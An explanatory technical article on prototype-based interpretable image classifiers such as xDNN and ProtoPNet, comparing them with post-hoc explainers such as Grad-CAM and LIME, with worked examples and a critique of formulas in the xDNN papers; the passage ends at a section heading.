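# Prototype-based interpretable classifiers and how they compare with post-hoc explanation

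## What is a prototype-based classifier, and what is the alternative?

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes by comparing each input with stored examples of those classes, called prototypes. Such a model might label a photograph "clay-coloured sparrow" because it is similar to a stored picture of that species, and show the user this comparison as the reason for the label. Most image classifiers compute a label through millions of numerical operations and give no reason for it, so anyone who wants one must apply a separate method to the finished model. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. Researchers who build prototype networks claim that their models' explanations are more trustworthy because they show comparisons the model made in reaching its answer.

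### From pixels to features

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging likeness because nearly every pixel value changes if a bird moves slightly to the left. Modern prototype classifiers therefore begin with a backbone, a neural network that turns the picture into numerical features, ideally giving similar numbers to pictures of similar things. *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* (Angelov and Soares, 2019) uses a pre-trained network, VGG-16, to obtain 4,096 numbers per image. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), instead keeps a rough map of the picture. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each, so that one cell can represent one part of the bird.

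The latent space is the space of all possible feature values, and the distance between an input and a prototype is measured in that space. Many models convert this distance into a similarity score, which rises as the distance shrinks. Nobody can read the features directly. The user sees two pictures side by side, but the model has compared two lists of numbers, and much of the later criticism of prototype networks starts from this difference.

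### Classification by example

The simplest rule of this kind gives a new input the class of the nearest stored example. This is nearest-neighbour classification, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951. In its plain form, it keeps the entire training set. A user can look up the neighbour that determined any one prediction, but when there are thousands of stored examples, no one can survey them all.

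Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, proposed keeping a small selection of training examples as prototypes and giving each new input the class of its nearest prototype. When every training example is a prototype, this is ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. To select prototypes, they draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate. They look for a small set whose balls cover as many training examples of their own class, and as few of other classes, as possible. Their preferred algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the balance between these goals.

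They tried it on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US Postal Service envelopes. The most accurate version kept only seven of the 1,005 ones but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, so a reader can see at a glance that people write a 1 in much the same way and a 0 in many ways. This version misclassified 2.49% of the test images, against 3.09% for the rule that stores every training image, though they warn that picking the best result from a range of settings understates the error. It also needed 3,372 prototypes, too many to read through easily. The early prototypes provided the readable summary, but after the first 458, each one covered no training image except itself, and the last gains in accuracy came from these special cases.

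Prototype-based classifiers also draw on other traditions. Learning vector quantization, invented by Teuvo Kohonen, starts with a set of prototypes and gradually shifts them towards training examples of their own class and away from the rest. This can reduce errors, but a shifted prototype is no longer a real example. Bien and Tibshirani count that as a loss for interpretation, because a blend of hundreds of English words means little to a reader. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, solves a new problem by recalling a solved one, as a mechanic recalls another car with the same symptoms. Fuzzy logic contributed rules of the form "IF the image resembles this prototype THEN it belongs to this class", in which resemblance is a matter of degree. xDNN expresses its prototypes as rules of this sort.

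### The first neural prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained the latent space and the prototypes together in one neural network. Its core is an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses an image into a short code and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that code. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. Each of the 15 prototypes was a point in the same 40-dimensional space and represented a whole image, and the decoder could turn any of them into a picture.

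To classify an image, the network encodes it as z and computes the squared distance ‖z − p_j‖² to each prototype p_j. It multiplies the 15 distances by a table of learned weights to get one score per digit, so every distance affects every class, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If each class had only one prototype, connected to it by a fixed weight of −1, the network would follow the nearest-prototype rule.

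Training minimises four costs at once:

- the classification error;
- the difference between each image and its reconstruction;
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image;
- the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype.

The last two loss terms are there for interpretability. In an experiment on pictures of cars, Li and colleagues removed the term that keeps each prototype close to a training image, and the decoded prototypes stopped looking like cars. When they removed only the term that keeps each training image close to a prototype, some prototypes were nearly identical and parts of the data had no prototype to represent them.

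The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. A network from 1998 had already reached 99.2%, so the digits could show little difference between the two. On the cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle, the network scored 93.5% and a version without the interpretable parts scored 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

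For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all decoded as sixes, and the network assigned that class a probability of 99.99%. Another prototype decoded as a 2, but its strongest weights connected it to 7 and 8. Li and colleagues point out that hiding the 2's tail turns it into a 7, and joining two of its ends turns it into an 8. Their explanation is reasonable, but a user who saw only the decoded image would have misjudged what the prototype did.

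The decoder was the weak point of this design. Each prototype is a free point in latent space, so the user sees only the decoder's reconstruction of it. All the car prototypes came out in the same average colour, and prototypes of clothing lost their stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned which features matter for the task, but blurred reconstruction could produce the same effect. Chen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images for natural photographs. A likely reason is that one short code must represent the pose, lighting and background of an entire scene. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) add in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that performance also suffers when each prototype has to represent a complete image.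 ProtoPNet has no decoder and uses patches of real training photographs as its prototypes.

### The bird photographs

The usual test for these later networks is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the pictures from Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Most species have about 60 photographs. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as particular belly colours.

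The task is hard because some sparrow species look almost identical even to expert birdwatchers, while birds of one species may be flying, swimming or half hidden by branches. A baseline that Wah and colleagues built identified 10.3% of birds in uncropped photographs, and another reached 17.3% when given the true part positions. Small parts often distinguish the species, which suits a model that compares parts. The part annotations also let researchers check where on the bird a prototype's match falls.

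According to the dataset's page at Caltech, its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which researchers commonly pretrain their backbones. A backbone's pretraining may therefore have included some of the test images. ProtoPNet's backbones are pretrained on ImageNet, as are many of the black-box networks researchers compare it with, so the overlap may inflate the scores of both.

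### Explaining a finished model

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches by where the explanation comes from. A self-interpretable network produces its prediction and explanation in the same pass, while a post-hoc method runs a separate explainer on a trained network without changing it. Grad-CAM and LIME are two of the best-known explainers.

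Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produces a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that mattered for a prediction. It needs a trained convolutional network, an image and a class of interest, say "tiger cat". The network processes the image as usual. Its last convolutional layer then holds a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps A¹, A² and so on, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, meaning how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose. It averages the gradients within map k into one weight αₖ and combines the maps:

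heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software enlarges and lays over the photograph. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog.

Such maps can expose a network's faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team balanced the pictures, accuracy on a test set rose from 82% to 90%. But a heat map doesn't show why a region counted. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the coarse map finds the cat without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat. A prototype is meant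 to supply that reason by showing what the region resembles.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out. The black box f classifies every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model g that predicts the black box's output from the list of patches present. The fit minimises

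Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of present and absent patches, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the answer short. The user sees the patches that raised the score, with the rest of the picture in grey. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard. Some behaviour escapes the method altogether. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no choice of patches can express that.

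### Local and global, faithful and plausible

The linear model in LIME is a local surrogate, a simple stand-in for the black box that is valid only around one input. It provides a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a global explanation, which describes the whole model independently of individual examples. Having one explanation does not provide the other, since a feature that matters across the model may play no part in a particular case, and vice versa. In a prototype classifier, the comparisons behind one label are a local explanation, and the full set of prototypes with their weights is a global one.

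Angelov and Soares use "local" and "global" in another sense. In xDNN, "local" decision-making means finding the best-matching prototype within each class, and "global" decision-making means picking the class whose best match scores highest. Both are steps in a single prediction, so "per-class decision" and "overall decision" are less confusing names for them.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will give convincing reasons for a classifier's outputs, with no guarantee that they match what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when,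 for instance, a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation shows how the model made it.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would not show what the classifier based its predictions on. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. One alternative is erasure, which means deleting what the explanation ranks as most important and checking whether the prediction changes.

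Selvaraju and colleagues ran a related check on Grad-CAM by masking patches of 2,510 images, measuring how much the class score changed, and comparing the result with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means perfect agreement. Older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so Grad-CAM agreed with the masking test more than they did, but still only weakly. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that a set of text classifiers used, but those classifiers were small and used at most ten features for each input, which is a far easier case than a deep image network.

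Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the autoencoder network and ProtoPNet, argues that built-in explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and that models said to have it must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. They cite attention weights, which some researchers treated as a built-in explanation of language models until later experiments cast doubt on that use. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because anything simpler than the model loses information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

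## How does xDNN choose prototypes and decide by rules?

xDNN is one of the simplest prototype networks because it trains no neural network of its own. It goes through the images of each class once and keeps some of them as prototypes. Angelov and Soares published the method in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2020, a few months after the preprint. For a small class, a reader can do the arithmetic by hand and so check two statements in their abstract: that the prototypes are actual training images, and that they are local peaks of the data density.

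Training has five stages, which Angelov and Soares call layers: features, density, typicality, prototypes and MegaClouds. Only the features layer has weights learned in the usual way.

### Features

xDNN's 4,096 features are the outputs of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, with the network's weights frozen at their pretrained values. They describe the picture as a whole and not any particular part of it. Older hand-designed features, or another pretrained network, would also work.

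Two rescalings follow. The first subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, and the second squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

x̂ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

x̄ = (x̂ − min x̂) / (max x̂ − min x̂)

If both steps treat each feature separately over the same images, the first makes no difference, because the second cancels any shift or stretch it introduced. The second step is also hard to reconcile with the claim that xDNN can keep learning as new images arrive, because a feature's smallest and largest values aren't known until all the images are in. A later image may have feature values outside the old range, and these won't lie between 0 and 1 unless the stored prototypes are all rescaled to a new range.

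### Density and typicality

xDNN trains on each class separately. The density of an image x depends on its distance from μ, the mean of the class:

D(x) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − μ‖²/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance, the average squared distance of the class's images from μ. The density is a Cauchy function, equal to 1 at the mean, one half at a distance of σ, and close to 0 far away. The name "density" makes sense because ‖x − μ‖² + σ² equals the average squared distance from x to all the images of the class. D(x) is σ² divided by that average, so an image that is close to the others on average has a high density.

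xDNN does not need to revisit old images to keep these numbers current. When image i arrives, it updates the mean and the average squared length, written q here:

μᵢ = ((i − 1)/i) μᵢ₋₁ + (1/i) xᵢ

qᵢ = ((i − 1)/i) qᵢ₋₁ + (1/i) ‖xᵢ‖²

The variance is then qᵢ − ‖μᵢ‖². Angelov and Soares give the recursive form of the density as

D(xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖² + qᵢ − ‖μᵢ‖²)

This formula adds the variance where the first divides by it, so their values differ. At the mean, the first gives 1 and this one gives 1/(1 + σ²). But both decrease with distance from the mean, so they rank the images of a class identically, and the choice of prototypes depends only on that ranking.

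Typicality is meant to turn density into a probability distribution, with a total of 1 over the whole space. If Nⱼ is the number of images that belong to prototype j, the formula is

τ(x) = Σⱼ Nⱼ D(x) / (Σⱼ Nⱼ ∫ D(x) dx)

Angelov and Soares describe typicality, τ, as multimodal, meaning that it has several peaks. That would require a separate density curve for each prototype. If D is the density around the class mean, as defined above, the Nⱼ cancel and τ is just D rescaled, with a single peak. The integral is also infinite when there are two or more features, because the Cauchy curve falls too slowly. These problems don't change any labels, because xDNN uses τ for plots and further data analysis, not to choose prototypes or classify.

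### When an image becomes a prototype

The first image of a class is its first prototype. For each later image, xDNN computes the density of the image and of every existing prototype p₁, ..., p_P. The image becomes a new prototype if

D(xᵢ) ≥ maxⱼ D(pⱼ) or D(xᵢ) ≤ minⱼ D(pⱼ)

Since density depends only on distance from the class mean, the condition has a simple meaning. The new image must be at least as close to the mean as the closest prototype, or at least as far from it as the farthest. Any other image joins the "data cloud" of its nearest prototype and changes that prototype's features. For a cloud that already has N images, the printed update is

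p ← (N/(N + 1)) p + (N/(N + 1)) x

The two weights add up to 2N/(N + 1), which is 1 for N = 1 but approaches 2 as the cloud grows, so the prototype of a large cloud would end up far from the cloud's own images. Angelov and Gu's *MICE* describes an earlier system from the same group, with weights N/(N + 1) and 1/(N + 1). These add up to 1 and keep p at the average of its cloud. The xDNN formula is probably a slip, though it appears in both the preprint and the journal version. Lancaster University's *eXplainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* page links to a Python implementation, and anyone repeating the experiments should check which weights the code uses.

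### One class worked by hand

Suppose a class has five images with one feature each, and their values arrive in the order 0.50, 0.60, 0.58, 0.90, 0.585. As in MICE, we update the mean with each new image before comparing the densities. The densities below come from the first formula.

| New image | Class mean | Its density | Densities of existing prototypes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | – | – | first prototype |
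| 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | new prototype |
| 0.58 | 0.560 | 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.34; 0.60 → 0.54 | new prototype (highest) |
| 0.90 | 0.645 | 0.26 | 0.50 → 0.52; 0.60 → 0.92; 0.58 → 0.85 | new prototype (lowest) |
| 0.585 | 0.633 | 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.52; 0.60 → 0.95; 0.58 → 0.87; 0.90 → 0.21 | joins 0.58 |

The second image automatically becomes a prototype. While there is only one prototype, its density is both the maximum and the minimum, so any image meets the condition, even an exact copy of the first. The third becomes a prototype although it is only 0.02 away from an existing one. The fifth has a density between the extremes, so it joins its nearest prototype, 0.58. That prototype's cloud had one image, so the weights add up to 1 even as printed, and the prototype moves halfway to the new image, to 0.5825. Four of the five images have become prototypes.

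### Are the prototypes density peaks?

xDNN's density peaks at the class mean, which the outlier at 0.90 has pulled up to 0.633, where there is no image. A person would probably place the peak between 0.58 and 0.60, where three of the five images lie. The density can have only one peak per class, because the average squared distance to all the images is always smallest at the mean, however many groups the images form. If half the photographs of a class show cars from the front and half from the side, the mean may fall in the gap between the two groups, and a stray image in that gap would have the highest density.

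The outlier became a prototype because its density was the lowest so far, which is the opposite of a peak. Such images may be worth keeping, since an unusual member of the class might otherwise have nothing similar to represent it. Angelov and Soares explain the condition as a sign that the image lies outside the influence of the existing prototypes, but the condition never measures the distance from the image to a prototype. A sixth image at 0.74 would be 0.14 away from its nearest prototype, 0.60, and would still join it, because its distance from the mean is moderate.

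Mislabelled photographs can also become prototypes this way. A picture of a cat in a folder of dogs will tend to lie far from the dogs' mean, so it has a good chance of being chosen. Because one close prototype is enough to decide a label, xDNN would then label similar cats as dogs. Bien and Tibshirani's selection method guards against this to some extent by penalising prototypes that cover examples of other classes, whereas xDNN chooses each class's prototypes without using examples from other classes. A user could at least spot the cat among the stored pictures and delete it without changing the other prototypes.

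### Are the prototypes real images?

For each prototype, xDNN stores the photograph that started the cloud and a list of features. The two match at first, but when another image joins the cloud, xDNN updates the features and keeps the same photograph. In the example, the user sees the image at 0.58 while the model measures distances to 0.5825. So the user sees a real training image, but the decision generally uses the average features of several images.

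In *Deep Rule-Based Classifier with Human-level Performance and Characteristics*, which describes xDNN's predecessor, Angelov and Gu make this distinction explicit by using a capital P for the prototype image and a small p for the mean features of the training images associated with it. The xDNN paper also uses separate symbols, but its abstract simply calls the prototypes "actual training data samples".

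The gap can be large enough to matter, and it depends on the order of the images. If the same five images arrive in the order 0.50, 0.90, 0.60, 0.58, 0.585, the first three become prototypes and the last two join 0.60, so the class has three prototypes instead of four. With weights that add up to 1, the third prototype ends at 0.588, closer to the image at 0.585 than to the image at 0.60 that the user sees. With the printed weights, it ends at 0.783, well away from every image in its cloud. Angelov and Soares report accuracy from repeated splits of the data, but they report no test of how much the prototypes change when the same images arrive in another order.

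### MegaClouds

Too many prototypes make a model hard to read, so the last training stage merges neighbouring clouds of the same class into larger regions called MegaClouds. The clouds form a Voronoi tessellation, in which each cloud covers the part of the latent space nearer to its prototype than to any other. Two clouds are neighbours if they touch.

This stage starts by putting the prototypes of all classes into one space, according to *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (Angelov and Soares, 2020), which presents a successor to xDNN. The xDNN paper presents the stage as part of training on one class at a time. Taken literally, that would merge all the clouds of a class, since they have the same label. Suppose that the class worked out above is class A and that class B has a single prototype at 0.75. Class A's prototypes at 0.50, 0.5825 and 0.60 are neighbours and form one MegaCloud. Its prototype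 at 0.90 forms another, because class B's prototype lies in between.

On iROADS, a set of 4,656 frames filmed from moving vehicles in seven kinds of road conditions, xDNN ended with 27 MegaClouds, about four per class. Angelov and Soares compare this with 521 prototypes for its predecessor. The comparison favors xDNN because a MegaCloud may contain many prototypes, and they do not report how many prototypes xDNN had before merging.

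It is also unclear what a MegaCloud contributes to a decision. Angelov and Soares write rules of the form "IF the image is like MegaCloud 1 OR MegaCloud 2 ... THEN class c", but define similarity only for prototypes. If an image's similarity to a MegaCloud is its similarity to the most similar prototype in it, merging simplifies the display without changing any label. The 27 pictures would then summarize the model, and a user would still need all the prototypes to see everything that can decide a label.

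### From similarity to a class

To classify a new image, xDNN extracts its features as before and computes its similarity to each prototype with the same Cauchy curve:

S(x, p) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − p‖²/σ²)

With λ_c for the best similarity within class c, the per-class and overall decisions are:

λ_c = maxⱼ S(x, p_c,ⱼ)

label = the class c with the largest λ_c

Suppose a new image is at 0.70 and σ² is 0.02 for both classes. Its best match in class A is the prototype at 0.60, with a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.01/0.02) = 0.67. Class B's prototype at 0.75 has a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.0025/0.02) = 0.89, so xDNN labels the image B.

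Angelov and Soares express the same computation as one rule per class:

IF (image ~ prototype 1) OR (image ~ prototype 2) OR ... THEN class c

The sign ~ means "is similar to". Each comparison holds to the degree S, and OR takes the largest of the degrees. The rule for class A holds to degree 0.67 and the rule for class B to degree 0.89. A single rule cannot determine the label, despite its IF...THEN form. An image may closely resemble a prototype of class A and still be assigned to class B because it resembles a class B prototype slightly more. A fair local explanation would show at least the winning prototype and the best match from the runner-up class.

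The rules also set no minimum similarity, so an image that resembles none of the prototypes still gets the label of the most similar one. xClass, which Lancaster University lists as an extension of xDNN, uses the recursive density to detect such images and can create new classes for them.

### The same rule as nearest-prototype classification

When σ² is the same for every prototype, xDNN's decision is nearest-prototype classification, the rule that Bien and Tibshirani used. S falls whenever the distance rises, so the most similar prototype in each class is the nearest one, and the most similar of these class winners is the nearest prototype overall. Splitting the choice into two steps makes the result easier to present but doesn't change it. When Angelov and Soares introduce xDNN's successor, they also write the winner-takes-all decision as a search for the nearest prototype, and they describe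 xDNN as splitting it into two stages.

If each class had its own scale, the rule would instead choose the class with the smallest distance relative to its own σ. Suppose that class A keeps σ² = 0.02, which is close to its actual variance, while class B's images are tightly packed, with σ² = 0.001. For the image at 0.70, class A's similarity remains 0.67 and class B's drops to 1/(1 + 0.0025/0.001) = 0.29. The label changes to A, although the nearest prototype belongs to B. Separate scales therefore favor widely scattered classes over compact ones. If every prototype had its own scale, the winning prototype within a class could change as well.

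It is unclear from the formulas which version xDNN uses. In the journal version, σ in the similarity formula has no index for a class or a prototype, which suggests a common scale, but the same symbol stands for the spread of a single class in the density formula. In the preprint, Angelov and Soares divide by a separate σᵢ² for each prototype. They also leave out the norm and the square, so the printed formula divides a list of 4,096 differences by a number and does not produce a single score. The earlier system gives some support to the common scale, since Gu and Angelov describe its per-class scores in *Highly interpretable hierarchical deep rule-based classifier* as following the "nearest prototype" principle.

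A user who understands "nearest" understands the whole decision rule as long as the prototypes share a common scale. If they have separate scales, the user also needs to know those scales, because they can reverse the result and two pictures side by side don't show them.

### The condition used for the lung scans

The journal version includes an experiment on computed tomography (CT) scans of lungs with and without COVID-19, which the preprint lacks. Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Explainable-by-Design Approach for COVID-19 Classification via CT-Scan*, had already reported this work in April 2020, with a third way for an image to become a prototype:

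‖p − x‖ > r

Here p is the nearest prototype and r is the radius of its cloud. This clause does what the other two do not, because it measures whether the image is far from the existing prototypes. The radius starts at √(2 − 2 cos 30°), about 0.52, which is the distance between two vectors of length 1 that point 30 degrees apart. After each absorbed image, its square becomes

r² ← (r² + 1 − ‖p‖²) / 2

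The journal version updates r in the same way but never uses it to choose a prototype or a label. The update probably comes from the earlier systems, which divide every feature vector by its length so that all vectors have length 1. xDNN instead uses 4,096 features, each between 0 and 1. Even if they average only 0.1, ‖p‖² is at least about 41 and the first update gives a squared radius of about −20, but a squared radius can't be negative.

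Both papers report 88.6% accuracy on the scans, with 33 prototypes for COVID-19 and 30 for the other class, and their other scores for the method are also identical. But the April paper describes 1,000 features from the GoogLeNet network and a condition with three clauses, while the journal version describes 4,096 features from VGG-16 and a condition with two. Two different set-ups are unlikely to give the same results throughout, so the figures probably come from a single experiment that at least one of the papers describes incorrectly.

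The number of prototypes is evidence for the three-clause condition. If images arrive in random order and the class mean has settled, the chance that the n-th image is the closest to the mean so far is about 1/n, and so is the chance that it is the farthest. These chances add up to about 11 prototypes for the 275 positive scans in the dataset, a third of the number reported. This is a rough estimate, since shifts in the mean and in the prototypes would add some. Extra copies of the scans would make little difference, because ten times as many images would add only four or five prototypes.

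There is a similar doubt about the other experiments. The preprint describes ten-fold cross-validation with 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. The journal version changes this to 90% and 10%, the usual split for ten folds. xDNN's accuracy on the two datasets that appear in both versions is identical to two decimal places, so the revision seems to have corrected the description without a new run.

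### The deep rule-based classifier

xDNN inherits most of this procedure from the deep rule-based classifier, or DRB, which Angelov and Gu published in 2018. DRB also makes a single pass through the images of each class, forms one OR rule per class, and chooses the best prototype within each class before choosing among the classes. It can use VGG-16 features or two older descriptors, GIST and HOG, which summarise the contours and textures of a picture. Because it scales all feature vectors to length 1, the distance between two images depends only on the angle between their vectors. For an angle θ the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ).

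On large datasets DRB may keep a huge number of prototypes, and Gu and Angelov acknowledge that this significantly impairs its interpretability. To address this, they arrange the prototypes in a hierarchy. The algorithm starts with the prototype of highest density and builds a chain by repeatedly moving to the nearest remaining prototype. It keeps the prototypes whose density is a local maximum along the chain, picks the training images most similar to them as the new prototypes, and filters these again until the set stops changing. The classifier then decides with the small top layer, while the bottom layer retains the detail. This procedure searches for local peaks and then ties each one back to a real image, so it fits the description in xDNN's abstract better than xDNN's own condition does.

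### The successor with a decision tree

*Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (DMR), which Angelov and Soares posted in February 2020, keeps xDNN's features, density and condition for new prototypes, but replaces the nearest-prototype decision with a sequence of comparisons. DMR ranks all prototypes by their error during training and arranges them in overlapping pairs: first and second, second and third, and so on. For a new image, it picks the more similar prototype in each pair. If the prototypes picked from two successive pairs both have a similarity of at least 0.9, the image gets the label of the more similar one. Otherwise, DMR moves down the list.

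This rule can miss the nearest prototype. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 to the three top-ranked prototypes and 0.99 to the tenth. The higher similarity in both of the first two pairs is 0.92, so DMR stops there without checking the tenth. An explanation of such a label has to include the ranking and the threshold as well as the matching picture. Angelov and Soares do not specify what happens to an image that fails every check.

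DMR also generates synthetic data for datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. It picks pairs of neighbouring images close to a prototype of the smaller class, adds random noise to their features, and creates new points between them until the classes have equal numbers of prototypes. Angelov and Soares report that DMR classified 94.31% of the images correctly on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 102 categories, against 90.62% for xDNN. Five months later, the journal version of the xDNN paper gave 94.31% as the result for xDNN itself, and listed a tree-based architecture and synthetic data as future work. Because the papers give the same figure for both methods, readers cannot tell from them how much the tree and the synthetic data helped. The synthetic data also weakens the explanations, because a prototype made from synthetic features has no photograph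 to show the user.

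## How does ProtoPNet learn parts of images as prototypes?

xDNN leaves its backbone unchanged and compares whole photographs. ProtoPNet trains its backbone together with its prototypes, and each prototype represents a small part of a bird. The network compares these parts with every region of a new photograph and adds up the matches, so a woodpecker's head and its wing both count towards the label. Chen and colleagues liken this to the way a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

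ProtoPNet is trained on bird photographs labeled by species. The labels don't mark parts such as heads or wings, so the model has to learn which parts are useful. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird, using the bounding boxes that come with the CUB dataset.

### 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes

The backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network, such as VGG-16, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121. Two extra layers then recombine the numbers within each cell of the grid without mixing neighbouring cells. The second ends in a sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The output for one photograph is the 7 by 7 grid described earlier, or 49 latent patches. Each patch corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its numbers also depend on pixels outside that square.

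A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a latent patch. Chen and colleagues give each class ten prototypes, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. For every photograph, the network computes the distance between each of the 49 latent patches and each prototype, which makes 98,000 distances. They fix the number of prototypes in advance, whereas xDNN adds prototypes as images arrive. A conference reviewer asked how they had chosen ten per class, and remarked that people probably look at fewer regions when they identify something.

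### From distance to similarity

For a latent patch z and a prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity score:

s = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the two are identical, and it also sets the highest possible score, ln(1/ε). Suppose ε is 0.0001. A squared distance of 0.01 then gives 1.01/0.0101 = 100, and ln 100 is about 4.6. Other distances give these scores:

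| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Over the middle of this range, each tenfold drop in squared distance adds about 2.2 points. Very close matches therefore score much higher than fairly close ones. By contrast, xDNN's similarity levels off near the prototype. With σ² = 1, it rises only from 0.990 to 0.999 as the squared distance falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

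Li and colleagues warn in their 2025 overview of prototype formulations that ProtoPNet's similarity score works less well in spaces with many dimensions, where all points tend to be far apart. The squared distance between two lists of 128 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 21, which gives a similarity score below 0.05. Training has to bring the patches that matter much closer together than that. Many later networks use cosine similarity instead, which depends on the angle between the two lists. According to *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), *This Looks Better than That* (2024) showed with its ProtoPNeXt network that this change is the main reason for the state-of-the-art accuracy of recent prototype networks.

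Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one per patch, which form an activation map. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, a step called max pooling. This score measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the photograph. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 for the head prototype of Brewer's sparrow.

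Because of max pooling, the class score doesn't depend on where each prototype matches best or on how the parts are arranged. A wing prototype that matched a patch above the head would add as much to the class score as one that matched equally well in the right place. The activation map can still show the user where the match occurred.

### Adding up the points

The last layer multiplies every similarity score by a weight and adds the products to get a score for each class. For class k, with s_j for the similarity to prototype j and w_kj for the weight that links the prototype to the class,

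score of class k = Σⱼ w_kj s_j

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues print part of the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, along with the evidence for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Class | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | third shown | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
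| | all others | | | 15.807 |
| | **total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | first shown | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | second shown | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | third shown | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | all others | | | 9.924 |
| | **total** | | | **16.886** |

The head prototype alone supplies almost a quarter of the winning total. If ε is 0.0001, its score corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, compared with 0.094 for the best of the rival's prototypes shown. After the softmax, the 15.85-point difference between the totals makes the winning class more than seven million times as probable as the rival. Nearly half of the winning total comes from prototypes that the printed example leaves out, so a reader can't reconstruct the result from the three pictures alone.

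Since a class score is a sum, Chen and colleagues can also combine several ProtoPNets by adding their scores. They describe the result as a combined scoring sheet with the same form. The combined sheet is longer, though, so with three networks and ten prototypes per class, a reader has 30 comparisons to check for each species.

### First training stage: shaping the latent space

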